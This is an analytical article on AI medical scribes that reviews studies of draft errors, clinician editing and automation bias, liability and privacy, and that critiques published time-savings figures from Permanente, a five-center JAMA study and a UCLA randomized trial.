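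Real scribes make the same kind of mistake. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes and found that two documented physical exams for telephone consultations. One note recorded the patient's rash as an exam finding even though the clinician had said aloud that an exam wasn't possible. Two of the scribes also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly taken it back. Drafts can also stray outside the clinician's specialty. At the Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, a draft advised continuing chemotherapy after a patient mentioned past cancer treatment.

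Unnecessary detail is a milder fault. One of the UC Davis drafts recorded that the patient could use a computer. Such details are true, but they make the important parts of a note harder to find.

Some products also suggest diagnosis and billing codes, so an error in the draft can affect the bill as well as the medical record.

### Editing, signing and filing

Dr. Weiss now reads the draft, adds the skipped doses, deletes "Lungs clear" and signs. If her scribe is built into the EHR, the note is already there. Otherwise she has to paste it in. After she signs, other clinicians will treat the note as her account of the visit and may copy parts of it into their own notes.

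Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit drafts. Taylor and colleagues obtained editing data from the scribe's vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Specialty probably explains some of this variation, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% and family doctors 8%. The data don't show whether a physician who changed nothing had read the draft carefully and found no errors or had barely looked at it.

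### How often drafts contain errors

The UC Davis pilot offers some of the best evidence from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and judged the quality of 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found no problems in 68% of the drafts. Omissions were the most common fault, found in 18% of drafts, followed by hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe garbled part of the actual conversation or attributed it to the wrong person.

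Most of these errors were minor, but 5.3% of the drafts contained at least one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician hadn't proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft with a potentially serious error each day.

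The true rates could be higher, because physicians checked the drafts against their own memories and may have forgotten the same details the scribe left out. Most also judged fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and the drafts they skipped may have differed from the ones they judged.

Fox and colleagues avoided the memory problem by comparing each note with a transcript. They ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of British doctors with actors playing patients, American outpatient visits and scenarios the researchers wrote. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and flagged 5,898 as important enough to examine. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. Only 618 remained, in 31.3% of the notes. Many of these concerned allergies, medications or patients' identities.

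None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the share to 24.8%. Clinicians who reviewed samples of the errors the method kept agreed with 32 of 33, so few of them are likely to be false alarms. The method may have rejected many more genuine errors. A physician reviewed nine that the AI models had rated as important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine.

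The researchers then changed how strict the checking was. The AI reviewer upheld 9.3% of a sample of possible errors with the original instructions, and the same model upheld 79% with more lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Error rates from different studies or vendors are therefore very hard to compare unless they used the same method.

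The unit of measurement matters as well. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe as affiliated with a vendor, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something that the notes left out. These rates sound tiny next to the ones from UC Davis. But a note has many sentences. If hallucinations were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one in a 25-sentence note would be

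1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 0.31,

or 31%. Errors probably cluster in certain notes, so the real share would be lower. The doctors considered 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

Physicians make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same visits. If those figures are roughly right, a fair estimate of the harm from scribes would count only the errors beyond those physicians would make themselves, and only those that remain after physicians edit the drafts. Most available rates are for unedited drafts.

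Human reviewers have generally found omissions the most common error. In the earlier studies Fox and colleagues reviewed, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. They are also harder to catch than false statements. A physician can see "Lungs clear" on the page and delete it, but to notice the missing pills she has to remember what Mr. Dunn told her. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that this brings back part of the work scribes were supposed to remove.

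Evidence on safety remains limited. Physicians in the UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", which is hard to convert into a rate. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a 2025 review of six studies, found that the studies seldom addressed transcription errors or fabricated content. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted entity validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, while 44% said the same about whether other physicians they know use the tool.

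### Note quality and length

Kaiser Permanente ran a larger check before it introduced its current scribe across the organization. Greene describes a 10-week pilot in early 2024 with more than 1,000 physicians and 63,000 patient encounters. Physicians could rate each draft from one to five stars, but they did so for only 14% of encounters, and those may not be typical. Of the rated drafts, 78% received four or five stars and 7% received one or two.

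The quality team also received 1,252 responses to a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI), a questionnaire that rates notes on qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. The average score was 4.35 out of 5. Thoroughness scored lowest, which fits the evidence on omissions. Staff read more than 3,600 written comments and reported problems to the vendor, which made changes during the pilot. Collecting this feedback is a sensible way to improve a product, but it doesn't show how the drafts compare with notes that physicians write themselves.

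Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have produced mixed results. In an outpatient clinic, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. The AI notes were better organized and more thorough but slightly less accurate. Even when thoroughness is a scribe's weakest quality, its notes can be more thorough than a busy clinician's. However, Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which 30 raters judged notes from 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standardized cases. The humans scored higher on every quality rated.

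Small differences in these scores don't mean much. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, two people used the standard PDQI to rate the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.07.

There is better evidence that scribes often make notes longer. The 2025 review reports increases of 30 to 50 words per note, and of 542 characters in one study. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) summarizes a quality improvement study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation, but their notes were longer. In the Dutch study, observers timed the doctors and found that a scribe saved 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation, but the notes were again longer, with more exam findings and plans and fewer symptoms. Emergency medicine may be an exception,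 since one study in the review of emergency departments found shorter notes with a scribe.

Longer notes may be more complete, but they take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, an extra 50 words take about 12 seconds. If three or four clinicians later read the whole note, together they would spend about as much extra time as the Dutch doctors saved by using a scribe, though many would skim it.

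### Review as a safeguard and a cost

Because drafts contain errors, the safety of a scribe depends on the clinician who checks them, and checking takes time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto seeing people who played patients, with and without a scribe. With a scribe, the physicians spent 11.2% of the encounter on documentation, down from 36.3% without one, a 69.1% reduction.

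That figure includes typing, handwriting and pasting, but not the time physicians spent reading the draft. The time between the end of the conversation and the finished note, measured separately, rose from an average of 155 seconds without a scribe to 209 with one. Physicians scrolled for 40 seconds with a scribe, compared with 10 without one, and waited 29 seconds for the draft. The whole encounter took 15.4 minutes without a scribe and 14.4 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

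The increase in time after the conversation was also not statistically significant (P = 0.06), and the physicians had to copy their notes into a separate records system, which a built-in scribe would avoid. Still, the study illustrates how a scribe can save a lot of typing but very little time overall. The scribe also leaves physicians with more to do after the patient has gone, whereas previously they would have finished much of the note during the visit.

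Physicians could save more time by reading drafts less carefully, and better drafts might encourage them to. Someone who finds an error in only one of every fifty drafts may start to skim. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias". *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, argues that this bias makes review an unstable safeguard. Participants in the psychiatric study had a related worry that reading the scribe's summary might influence how clinicians think about the patient.

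The concern is plausible, but there isn't much direct evidence for it with scribes. Taylor and colleagues found that many notes went unedited, but they didn't report whether editing declined during the two-month pilot. They recommend that health systems track unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance. Even a clear decline in editing would be ambiguous, because better drafts need fewer edits. A more convincing test would be to plant known errors in drafts of varying quality and count how many clinicians catch.

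Software could do some of the checking, but it seems to have the same weakness as people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, tested AI models as reviewers of scribes' notes. The models could verify what a note contained, but with one exception they did little better than chance at detecting what it left out. A typical AI reviewer might therefore flag "Lungs clear" in Mr. Dunn's note but miss the skipped pills.

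### Responsibility for the signed note

Official guidance generally makes the clinician responsible for the note. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an Australian safety commission holds clinicians responsible for the quality and accuracy of a scribe's summaries, and the medical regulator in Manitoba, Canada, requires them to verify AI-generated content before it enters the record. US physicians likewise sign their notes as their own, even when another person or software drafted them. If "Lungs clear" had stayed in the record and contributed to a missed diagnosis, Dr. Weiss would have had to explain why she signed the note.

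This makes some sense, because she is the only one who both saw the patient and read the draft. But she can't fix the software, and if clinicians bear all the liability, vendors have less reason to reduce errors. Many physicians want the rules clarified. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks were the first choice of 31%, about twice the 14% expected if first choices were evenly spread. New requirements on patient consent and on disclosing AI use to patients ranked lowest on average. The question was about physicians' own trust, and patients might rank the actions differently.

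### Recordings and privacy

A scribe creates a recording and usually a transcript, and both can contain things that would never go into a note. Mr. Dunn might mention his daughter's divorce while Dr. Weiss measures his blood pressure. Greene reports that Kaiser Permanente does not keep the audio. Other arrangements let the vendor store recordings and transcripts for a limited period, such as 30 days.

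In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution hadn't provided, compared with 42% for tools it had. The difference is reasonable because US privacy law requires a contract between a medical practice and any vendor that handles its patients' data. A hospital has lawyers and security staff to negotiate that contract, but a physician who signs up for an app on her own may not have one.

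But 42% is still a lot of concern about software that an employer has presumably vetted. Privacy was also the only area in the survey where more physicians expected AI to do harm than expected it to do good, and 86% said data privacy assurances from their practice and EHR vendor were important for adopting AI.

Deleting recordings quickly reduces the damage a security breach could do, but it also destroys the best evidence of what people said. If Mr. Dunn later insisted that he had told Dr. Weiss about the skipped pills, and she had signed the draft without adding them, the recording could have shown whether he told her.

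## The time savings cited in HIT Consultant's analysis

Clinicians have to check every draft, so a scribe saves time only if reading and correcting take less time than the typing it replaces. Garewal cites two estimates of the net saving. The estimate for The Permanente Medical Group is a total of roughly 15,791 hours of documentation. The estimate from the five-center JAMA study is a rate of about 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of patient care. Permanente's saving per visit is probably smaller than the JAMA study's, although Garewal introduces the JAMA study as controlled research with "a more measured outcome" than Permanente's.

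### Permanente's total, per visit and per physician

Garewal links the 15,791 hours to a news briefing from Advisory Board, a healthcare research company. The figure originally comes from an analysis that Permanente's own researchers published in the journal NEJM Catalyst. Garewal doesn't mention how many visits or physicians it covers. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* gives both numbers. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 physicians used the scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters. The saving per encounter was therefore

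15,791 × 3,600 ÷ 2,576,627 ≈ 22 seconds.

Divided among the 7,260 physicians, the time saved comes to about 2.2 hours each over some 15 months, or roughly two minutes a week. That is less than 0.1% of their working time if they all worked 40-hour weeks throughout.

A saving of 22 seconds is small next to some other results. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared clinicians in a three-month pilot with colleagues outside it and found a median reduction of 2.4 minutes of EHR time per appointment, which is more than six times as long. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2.4 minutes includes all EHR time, not just notes.

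The time saved is also far below what the AMA's news service had led readers to expect. An earlier AMA article about Permanente's scribes had the headline "AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day". Some doctors may well have saved that much, but at 22 seconds a visit, a doctor would need to see about 163 patients a day to save an hour.

### How Permanente estimated the saving

Permanente's researchers estimated the hours saved by comparing physicians who used the scribe with physicians who didn't. The comparison matters because note-writing time can change for reasons unrelated to scribes.

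*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports that in the group's earlier 10-week pilot, scribe users' average time in notes fell from 5.3 minutes per encounter to 4.8, while nonusers' fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Subtracting the nonusers' 0.3-minute drop from the users' 0.5-minute drop leaves 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, per encounter that might be credited to the scribe. This estimate is very rough because the published averages have only one decimal place, and the true difference could be anything from about zero to 24 seconds.

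A comparison with nonusers is less reliable when the two groups already differed. Lee writes in *How AI is giving physicians more time for what matters most* that physicians at Permanente could choose whether to use the scribe. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that those who chose it tended, before using it, to spend more time per appointment on notes, orders and chart review, and to have fewer visits a day. Physicians who spend unusually long on notes have more time to cut, and some might have cut it without the scribe.

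The total also combines two products, since Permanente changed vendors between the pilot and the 2024 rollout, and it covers only documentation. The American Medical Association reports that scribe users also spent less time on orders and less pajama time than nonusers, but slightly more time on their EHR inbox. It describes several of the reductions as statistically significant, but with records from 2.5 million encounters, a difference of a few seconds can easily be significant, so this doesn't establish that the savings were large.

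### A few heavy users

The average of 2.2 hours per physician describes few of them well, because their use of the scribe varied widely. Only 3,447 of the 7,260 physicians used it in at least 100 encounters, and the top third of users accounted for 89% of all activations. If each activation was one encounter, these 2,420 physicians used the scribe about 950 times each, or 15 times a week, while the other 4,840 averaged 59 times each, or less than once a week.

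Permanente Medicine adds that high users saved two and a half times as much per note as less frequent users. Combining this with the shares above gives a rough idea of who saved what. Let *s* be the seconds a less frequent user saved per encounter:

(2,293,000 × 2.5*s*) + (283,000 × *s*) = 15,791 × 3,600

The solution is about 9.5 seconds for less frequent users and 24 seconds for heavy users. On these assumptions, a physician in the top third saved about 6.2 hours over the whole period, or six minutes a week. The others saved about nine minutes each in total. Many physicians joined partway through, so their weekly savings while using the scribe would have been somewhat larger.

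Physicians who rarely used the scribe said it didn't work with their note templates, or felt that editing a draft took longer than typing a note from scratch. Some may have been right, since a physician with a good template and a simple visit might have very little typing to save.

### Converting hours into days and years

The American Medical Association equates the 15,791 hours with 1,794 eight-hour workdays, which is an arithmetic mistake, since 15,791 divided by 8 is about 1,974. The sentence it quotes from the study has "1,794 working days", without the length of a day. The study's figures would be consistent if a working day were 8.8 hours, so the news writer may have added "eight-hour".

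Permanente's publications differ on how many years the 1,794 days saved amount to. Permanente Medicine calls them "nearly five years of work hours" and Lee calls them nearly seven. Dividing by 365 gives 4.9 years, and dividing by 260, the number of weekdays in a year, gives 6.9. Seven is the better conversion because few physicians work every day of the year, but neither figure is much use to a hospital executive without the number of physicians who shared the saving, which was 7,260.

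### What the 84% and 82% measure

Garewal also reports that 84% of physicians saw a positive effect on communication and 82% saw an improvement in work satisfaction. Kaiser Permanente attributes the 84% to a survey that 102 physicians completed. The 82% probably comes from the same survey, since Permanente Medicine reports the two together. Readers could mistake these percentages for the views of thousands of physicians because they appear next to a figure for a whole medical group. Only physicians in adult and family medicine took part in the survey, and 8% of them had never used the scribe.

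The 84% figure comes from a question about whether scribes had a positive impact on interactions during visits. The Division of Research gives 88% for what seems to be the same question. With 102 respondents, the difference is about four people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

But these physicians don't seem representative of scribe users. Two-thirds said they used the scribe five or more days a week, and 63% used it at every in-person visit. Across Permanente, about two-thirds of users averaged less than one encounter a week with it. Use was growing, and primary care was among the most enthusiastic departments, so some physicians may have answered the survey after they had become regular users. Physicians who liked the software were probably also more likely to reply.

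Patients saw a smaller change. In a separate survey with 118 responses, 39% said their doctor had spent more time than usual speaking directly to them, while 56% reported no effect. The physicians and patients answered different questions, so the gap doesn't prove the physicians wrong. Doctors could reasonably feel that a conversation went better even if they didn't spend more time talking.

Neither percentage measures time, and physicians' impressions are a poor substitute for logged time. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians, the vast majority thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Measured savings were largest among physicians who had spent relatively more time on documentation beforehand.

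### The JAMA study's sample and its three measures

Garewal describes the JAMA research as "a study of 1,800 clinicians", but Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581. Of these, 1,809 were adopters, who received access to an AI scribe, whether or not they used it. The other 6,772 worked in the same divisions or departments but did not receive access. Garewal's description omits this control group, which is the study's most useful feature because it allows adopters to be compared with similar clinicians who had no access.

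The five centers were Mass General Brigham, Emory Healthcare, Yale New Haven Health, and the University of California's health systems in San Francisco and Davis. They introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, using products from Ambience, Nuance and Abridge, alone or in combination. Each center decided who was eligible. Some limited access to clinicians with enough patients or those nominated by their leaders, and at least one had no restrictions. At four of the five, eligible clinicians chose whether to opt in.

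Adoption ranged from 64% of the clinicians studied at Yale to 7% at Mass General Brigham, which supplied about three-quarters of the comparison group. All five centers used Epic's EHR, so the researchers could take the same three measures from its monthly logs: total EHR time, documentation time and work outside work, each per 8 scheduled hours.

The measures overlap, so their savings can't be added together. A note that a physician writes at 9 pm counts in all of them. Garewal writes that scribe users saved 16 minutes of documentation "and spent 13 fewer minutes in the medical record". The 16 minutes is the change in note-writing, and the 13 is the change in all EHR work, including note-writing, but a reader could mistake them for a total saving of 29 minutes.

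### Difference-in-differences

The researchers estimated the effect of scribes using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. The non-adopters' change is used to estimate what would have happened to the adopters without scribes.

Adopters' average documentation time fell from 2.68 hours to 2.57 per 8 scheduled hours. Non-adopters' rose from 2.55 to 2.66. The calculation is

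(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes less.

Only half of the published saving, about 6.6 minutes, is a fall in adopters' own documentation time. The other half reflects an increase in their colleagues' documentation time that adopters seem to have avoided. A clinician who compared her own logs from before and after getting a scribe might therefore see a much smaller saving, even if the published figure is right.

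The study's main estimate, 16.0 minutes, comes from a statistical model that makes the same kind of comparison more carefully. It compares each clinician with herself over time, removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, and adjusts for how many patients the clinician saw. It also uses the date each adopter got access, whereas the simple averages start the "after" period for everyone at a center when its first clinician gets a scribe. That period therefore includes months in which many future adopters were still typing their own notes.

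| Time per 8 scheduled hours | Adopters, before and after | Non-adopters, before and after | Simple difference | Model's estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 2.68 to 2.57 hours | 2.55 to 2.66 hours | 13 minutes less | 16.0 minutes less (13.7 to 18.3 less) |
| Total EHR time | 7.36 to 6.77 hours | 7.03 to 6.87 hours | 26 minutes less | 13.4 minutes less (9.1 to 17.7 less) |
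| Work outside work | 3.53 to 3.28 hours | 3.53 to 3.50 hours | 13 minutes less | 3.1 minutes less (6.8 less to 0.5 more) |

The model cut the simple difference roughly in half for total EHR time and removed most of it for work outside work. The model's estimates are better because a change that began before an adopter received a scribe can't be an effect of the scribe. A hospital that just compares averages before and after a rollout could easily report twice the saving that the model would estimate.

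Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without scribes, adopters' and non-adopters' times would have changed in the same way. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were moving together before adoption. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the gap for each month before adoption and found that most of the confidence intervals included zero. That supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since the groups could have diverged later for some other reason.

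### Documentation, total EHR time and evenings

The 16.0-minute saving is a 10% reduction in documentation time, and the 13.4-minute saving is a 3% reduction in total EHR time. The confidence intervals are fairly narrow, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

Total EHR time fell 2.6 minutes less than documentation time did. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other EHR work, such as reading charts and answering messages. Permanente's small increase in inbox time fits this explanation, but the two confidence intervals in the JAMA study overlap, so its figures alone don't show that other work increased.

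The saving of 3.1 minutes in work outside work was not statistically significant. Pennic (2026), in *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems*, reports this under the heading "No Change in 'Pajama Time'". That is a little too strong, because the confidence interval runs from a saving of almost seven minutes to an increase of half a minute, so a small saving is quite plausible. The reduction also became significant in analyses that left out Mass General Brigham or UC Davis, and with a different estimator designed for staggered rollouts. These results suggest that scribes may save a few minutes of after-hours work for every 8 scheduled hours, but not the whole evenings that some physicians hoped for.

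### Larger savings in primary care and with frequent use

The averages combine groups of clinicians who gained very different amounts:

| Group of adopters | Number | Documentation minutes saved | Total EHR minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 509 | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| Medical specialties | 1,080 | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Surgical specialties | 220 | 7.0 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Attending physicians, including fellows | 1,574 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
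| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 198 | 27.6 | 39.3 |
| Women | 1,047 | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| Men | 762 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Used a scribe in at least half of visits | 577 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Used it less often, or use unknown | 1,232 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Primary care clinicians saved about twice as much documentation time as those in medical specialties. They had been spending more time in the EHR, and much of a primary care visit is conversation, which a scribe can capture. In TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, Rotenstein called the primary care saving "actually a big deal" and said the subgroup results were more useful to health system leaders than the overall average.

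For an article about physicians, the figures for attending physicians (those who have finished training) matter more than the headline average. Attending physicians saved 13.3 minutes of documentation time and only 8.2 minutes of total EHR time. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and residents raised the average. Residents who adopted scribes saved an estimated 94.4 minutes of documentation time, but there were only 37 of them, too few to support much of a conclusion.

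Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* repeats the study's figure that only about 32% of adopters used a scribe in at least half of their visits. That figure is probably too low, because it is 577 out of all 1,809 adopters, including 452 for whom the researchers had no usage data because some vendors couldn't supply it. Among the 1,357 whose use they could measure, 43% used a scribe that often.

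Studies also define frequent users differently, so a "high user" in one might not qualify as one in another. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that most earlier studies set the threshold at using a scribe for 60% to 70% of notes. Permanente counted its top third of physicians by scribe use, however often they used it.

### Access, use and the decision to opt in

Counting everyone with access as an adopter dilutes the estimated effect. Suppose half of the clinicians with access use a scribe and save 32 minutes, while the other half never open it and save nothing. The average is 16 minutes, which describes neither group. Similarly, in the JAMA study, weighting the 27.3 minutes for frequent users and the 9.8 minutes for everyone else by group size gives 15.4 minutes, close to the overall estimate.

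Rotenstein and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, and it is right for some purposes. A hospital that pays for 1,000 licenses wants to know what it gets from all of them, including the ones that sit idle. A physician deciding whether to use a scribe regularly would care more about how much time regular users save. The 27.3 minutes is only a rough guide to that, because clinicians decided for themselves how much to use the scribe. Clinicians who saved time had a reason to keep using it, while the others probably stopped. Pushing reluctant clinicians to use a scribe in more visits might therefore save less time than the table suggests.

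Opting in creates a related problem for the main estimate. Before they had scribes, adopters spent about 20 minutes more in the EHR per 8 scheduled hours than non-adopters and saw about two more patients a week. Difference-in-differences compares changes, so it can account for a lasting gap like this, but the estimate can still be biased if the reason for opting in also affects later outcomes. For example, a physician might ask for a scribe during an unusually bad few months, and her documentation time might then have fallen even without one, making the scribe look more effective than it is. The bias could also go the other way if clinicians with steadily growing workloads were the most eager to sign up.

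To check this, the researchers dropped everyone who never adopted a scribe and compared adopters only with clinicians who would get one later. The later adopters are a more similar group because they had also wanted scribes, or at least ended up with them. The results barely changed. They also held up when the researchers left out each center in turn, left out residents, or stopped adjusting for the number of visits. These checks can't rule out a bias in *when* clinicians opted in, so randomized trials are worth having.

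The study has other limits. Its clinicians all worked at academic centers, where many physicians see relatively few patients because they also teach and do research. The most reliable estimates cover only the first five months after adoption, when clinicians might still be learning to edit drafts efficiently. Several of the authors had ties to scribe companies, and Mass General Brigham had an investment in Abridge. These interests would favor finding large savings, so they are less of a worry given that the authors call the savings "modest".

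### What the savings come to in a week

The median physician in the AMA survey spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care. If all of those were scheduled hours in the JAMA sense, the weekly saving would be

16.0 × 35 ÷ 8 = 70 minutes of documentation,

with a confidence interval from 60 to 80 minutes. The saving in total EHR time would be 59 minutes. Using the estimates for attending physicians instead gives 58 minutes of documentation and 36 minutes of total EHR time. A primary care clinician would save almost two hours of documentation.

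These figures are probably too high for many physicians. "Direct patient care" can include hospital rounds and phone calls, which scheduled hours leave out. Adopters in the JAMA study averaged 28.2 visits a week before they had scribes. If each visit filled a half-hour slot, they had about 14 scheduled hours a week and would save only 28 minutes a week.

With the same half-hour slots, eight scheduled hours would hold 16 visits, so the 16 minutes of documentation time saved in the JAMA study comes to about one minute per visit. With 20-minute slots, it would be 40 seconds. Both are well above Permanente's 22 seconds, even though the JAMA figure includes visits where physicians didn't use the scribe. Permanente's physicians already wrote quick notes, which explains part of the gap. The 22 seconds saved is about 7% of the 5.3 minutes that scribe users in the pilot had been spending per encounter,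 compared with a 10% reduction in the JAMA study.

### How fairly Garewal used the two sources

Garewal reported the numbers accurately. The 15,791 hours, the 84% and the 82% all appear in Permanente's publications, and the 16 and 13 minutes are correct roundings. "One additional patient every two weeks" is also a correct rounding of the study's estimate of 0.49 extra visits a week. Garewal deserves some credit for following Permanente's large total with a less flattering study.

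But Garewal's comparison is misleading because it sets a total against a rate, and the total sounds more impressive only because it covers 2.6 million encounters. Permanente's analysis also had a comparison group, so "controlled research" doesn't distinguish the JAMA study from it. Vincent Liu, who co-wrote the Permanente analysis, also co-wrote a commentary published alongside the JAMA study. *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* from Becker's reports that Liu and colleagues considered the JAMA study confirmation that AI can reduce documentation time.

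Garewal then argues that modest savings "still compound across a large ambulatory footprint, which is why systems keep on buying". The savings do add up, since 1,000 physicians who each save 70 minutes a week save 1,167 hours between them. But they save a minute or so at a time between patients, and a health system can't pool those minutes into a new clinic session. Garewal also cites no evidence that this total is what persuades health systems to buy scribes.

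The analysis's most serious omissions are that clinicians mostly volunteered, that frequent users saved far more time than the rest, and that after-hours work didn't clearly fall. HIT Consultant had already published some of this in Pennic's April 1 report, which included the after-hours result, the 32% figure and the senior author's doubt that such modest savings fully account for lower burnout. That report mistakenly gave the savings "per 8-hour shift" when the study measured them per 8 hours of scheduled patients.

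Akula's August 6 opinion piece uses the same JAMA figures. It correctly gives the saving as 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled care, but later refers to a "16-minute-a-day version of the story". A clinician with 14 scheduled hours a week would save closer to six minutes per working day. Akula also describes the research as a study of return on investment, but Rotenstein and colleagues couldn't calculate a return because they estimated some extra revenue without measuring what the scribes cost.

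## Randomized trials and direct measurements

Both of Garewal's estimates compare clinicians who mostly chose to have a scribe with clinicians who didn't, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the differences between the two groups. Two trials in the December 2025 issue of NEJM AI avoid this problem by randomly assigning which clinicians get a scribe, or when they get one.

### What random assignment fixes

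If researchers randomly assign a few hundred physicians to groups, the groups should be alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as typing speed, enthusiasm for new software and how busy the next two months will be. Any remaining differences are due to chance, which the confidence interval takes into account.

Random assignment doesn't hide the treatment, though. A drug trial can give the control group a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a scribe. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, lists a follow-up analysis of one of the two trials as "open", meaning without masking. The lack of masking probably matters little for logged time, but it matters more for questionnaires. A physician who hoped for relief may report some, and one who wanted a scribe but was assigned to the control group may answer more negatively than she otherwise would. Both reactions would make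 scribes look better.

The participants are also still volunteers, so a trial can estimate how scribes affect physicians willing to try one. The effect on reluctant physicians could be quite different.

### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* tested two products, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla. The researchers recruited 313 outpatient physicians through department emails and referrals from leaders, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. The 238 who qualified came from 14 specialties. From November 4, 2024 to January 3, 2025, a third of them had access to DAX Copilot, a third had access to Nabla, and a third worked as usual. The researchers constrained the random assignment so that the groups started with similar note-writing times, burnout scores and clinic days per week.

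| Outcome, compared with usual care | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | 9.5% less (17.2% less to 1.8% less) | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) |
| Mini-Z total, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

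The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only Nabla reduced note-writing time significantly, and the saving was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the averages behind the percentage. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, went from 4:22 to 4:04, a drop of 18 seconds. Without a control group, the saving would have appeared to be 41 seconds a note, but the net saving was about 23 seconds, nearly the same as Permanente's 22.

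Notes took Nabla users 9.5% less time than they would have if those users had improved only as much as the control group. UCLA Health incorrectly describes the Nabla group's drop as "9.5% larger" than the control group's. It was more than twice as large, at 41 seconds compared with 18.

The averages also include a lot of notes that no scribe touched. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of 23,653 visits and DAX in 33.5% of 24,696. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits in which physicians used it, and each visit produced one note, the saving in those visits was

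23 ÷ 0.295 ≈ 78 seconds.

That is a much better result for a physician who plans to use the scribe all day, although physicians presumably chose to use it in the visits that suited it best.

DAX may still save time, because the confidence interval for its result includes savings of up to 9.4%. In the direct comparison, Nabla users' note time fell 7.8% more than DAX users' did, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. That is weak evidence that Nabla was faster than DAX in late 2024, and vendors have updated both products since.

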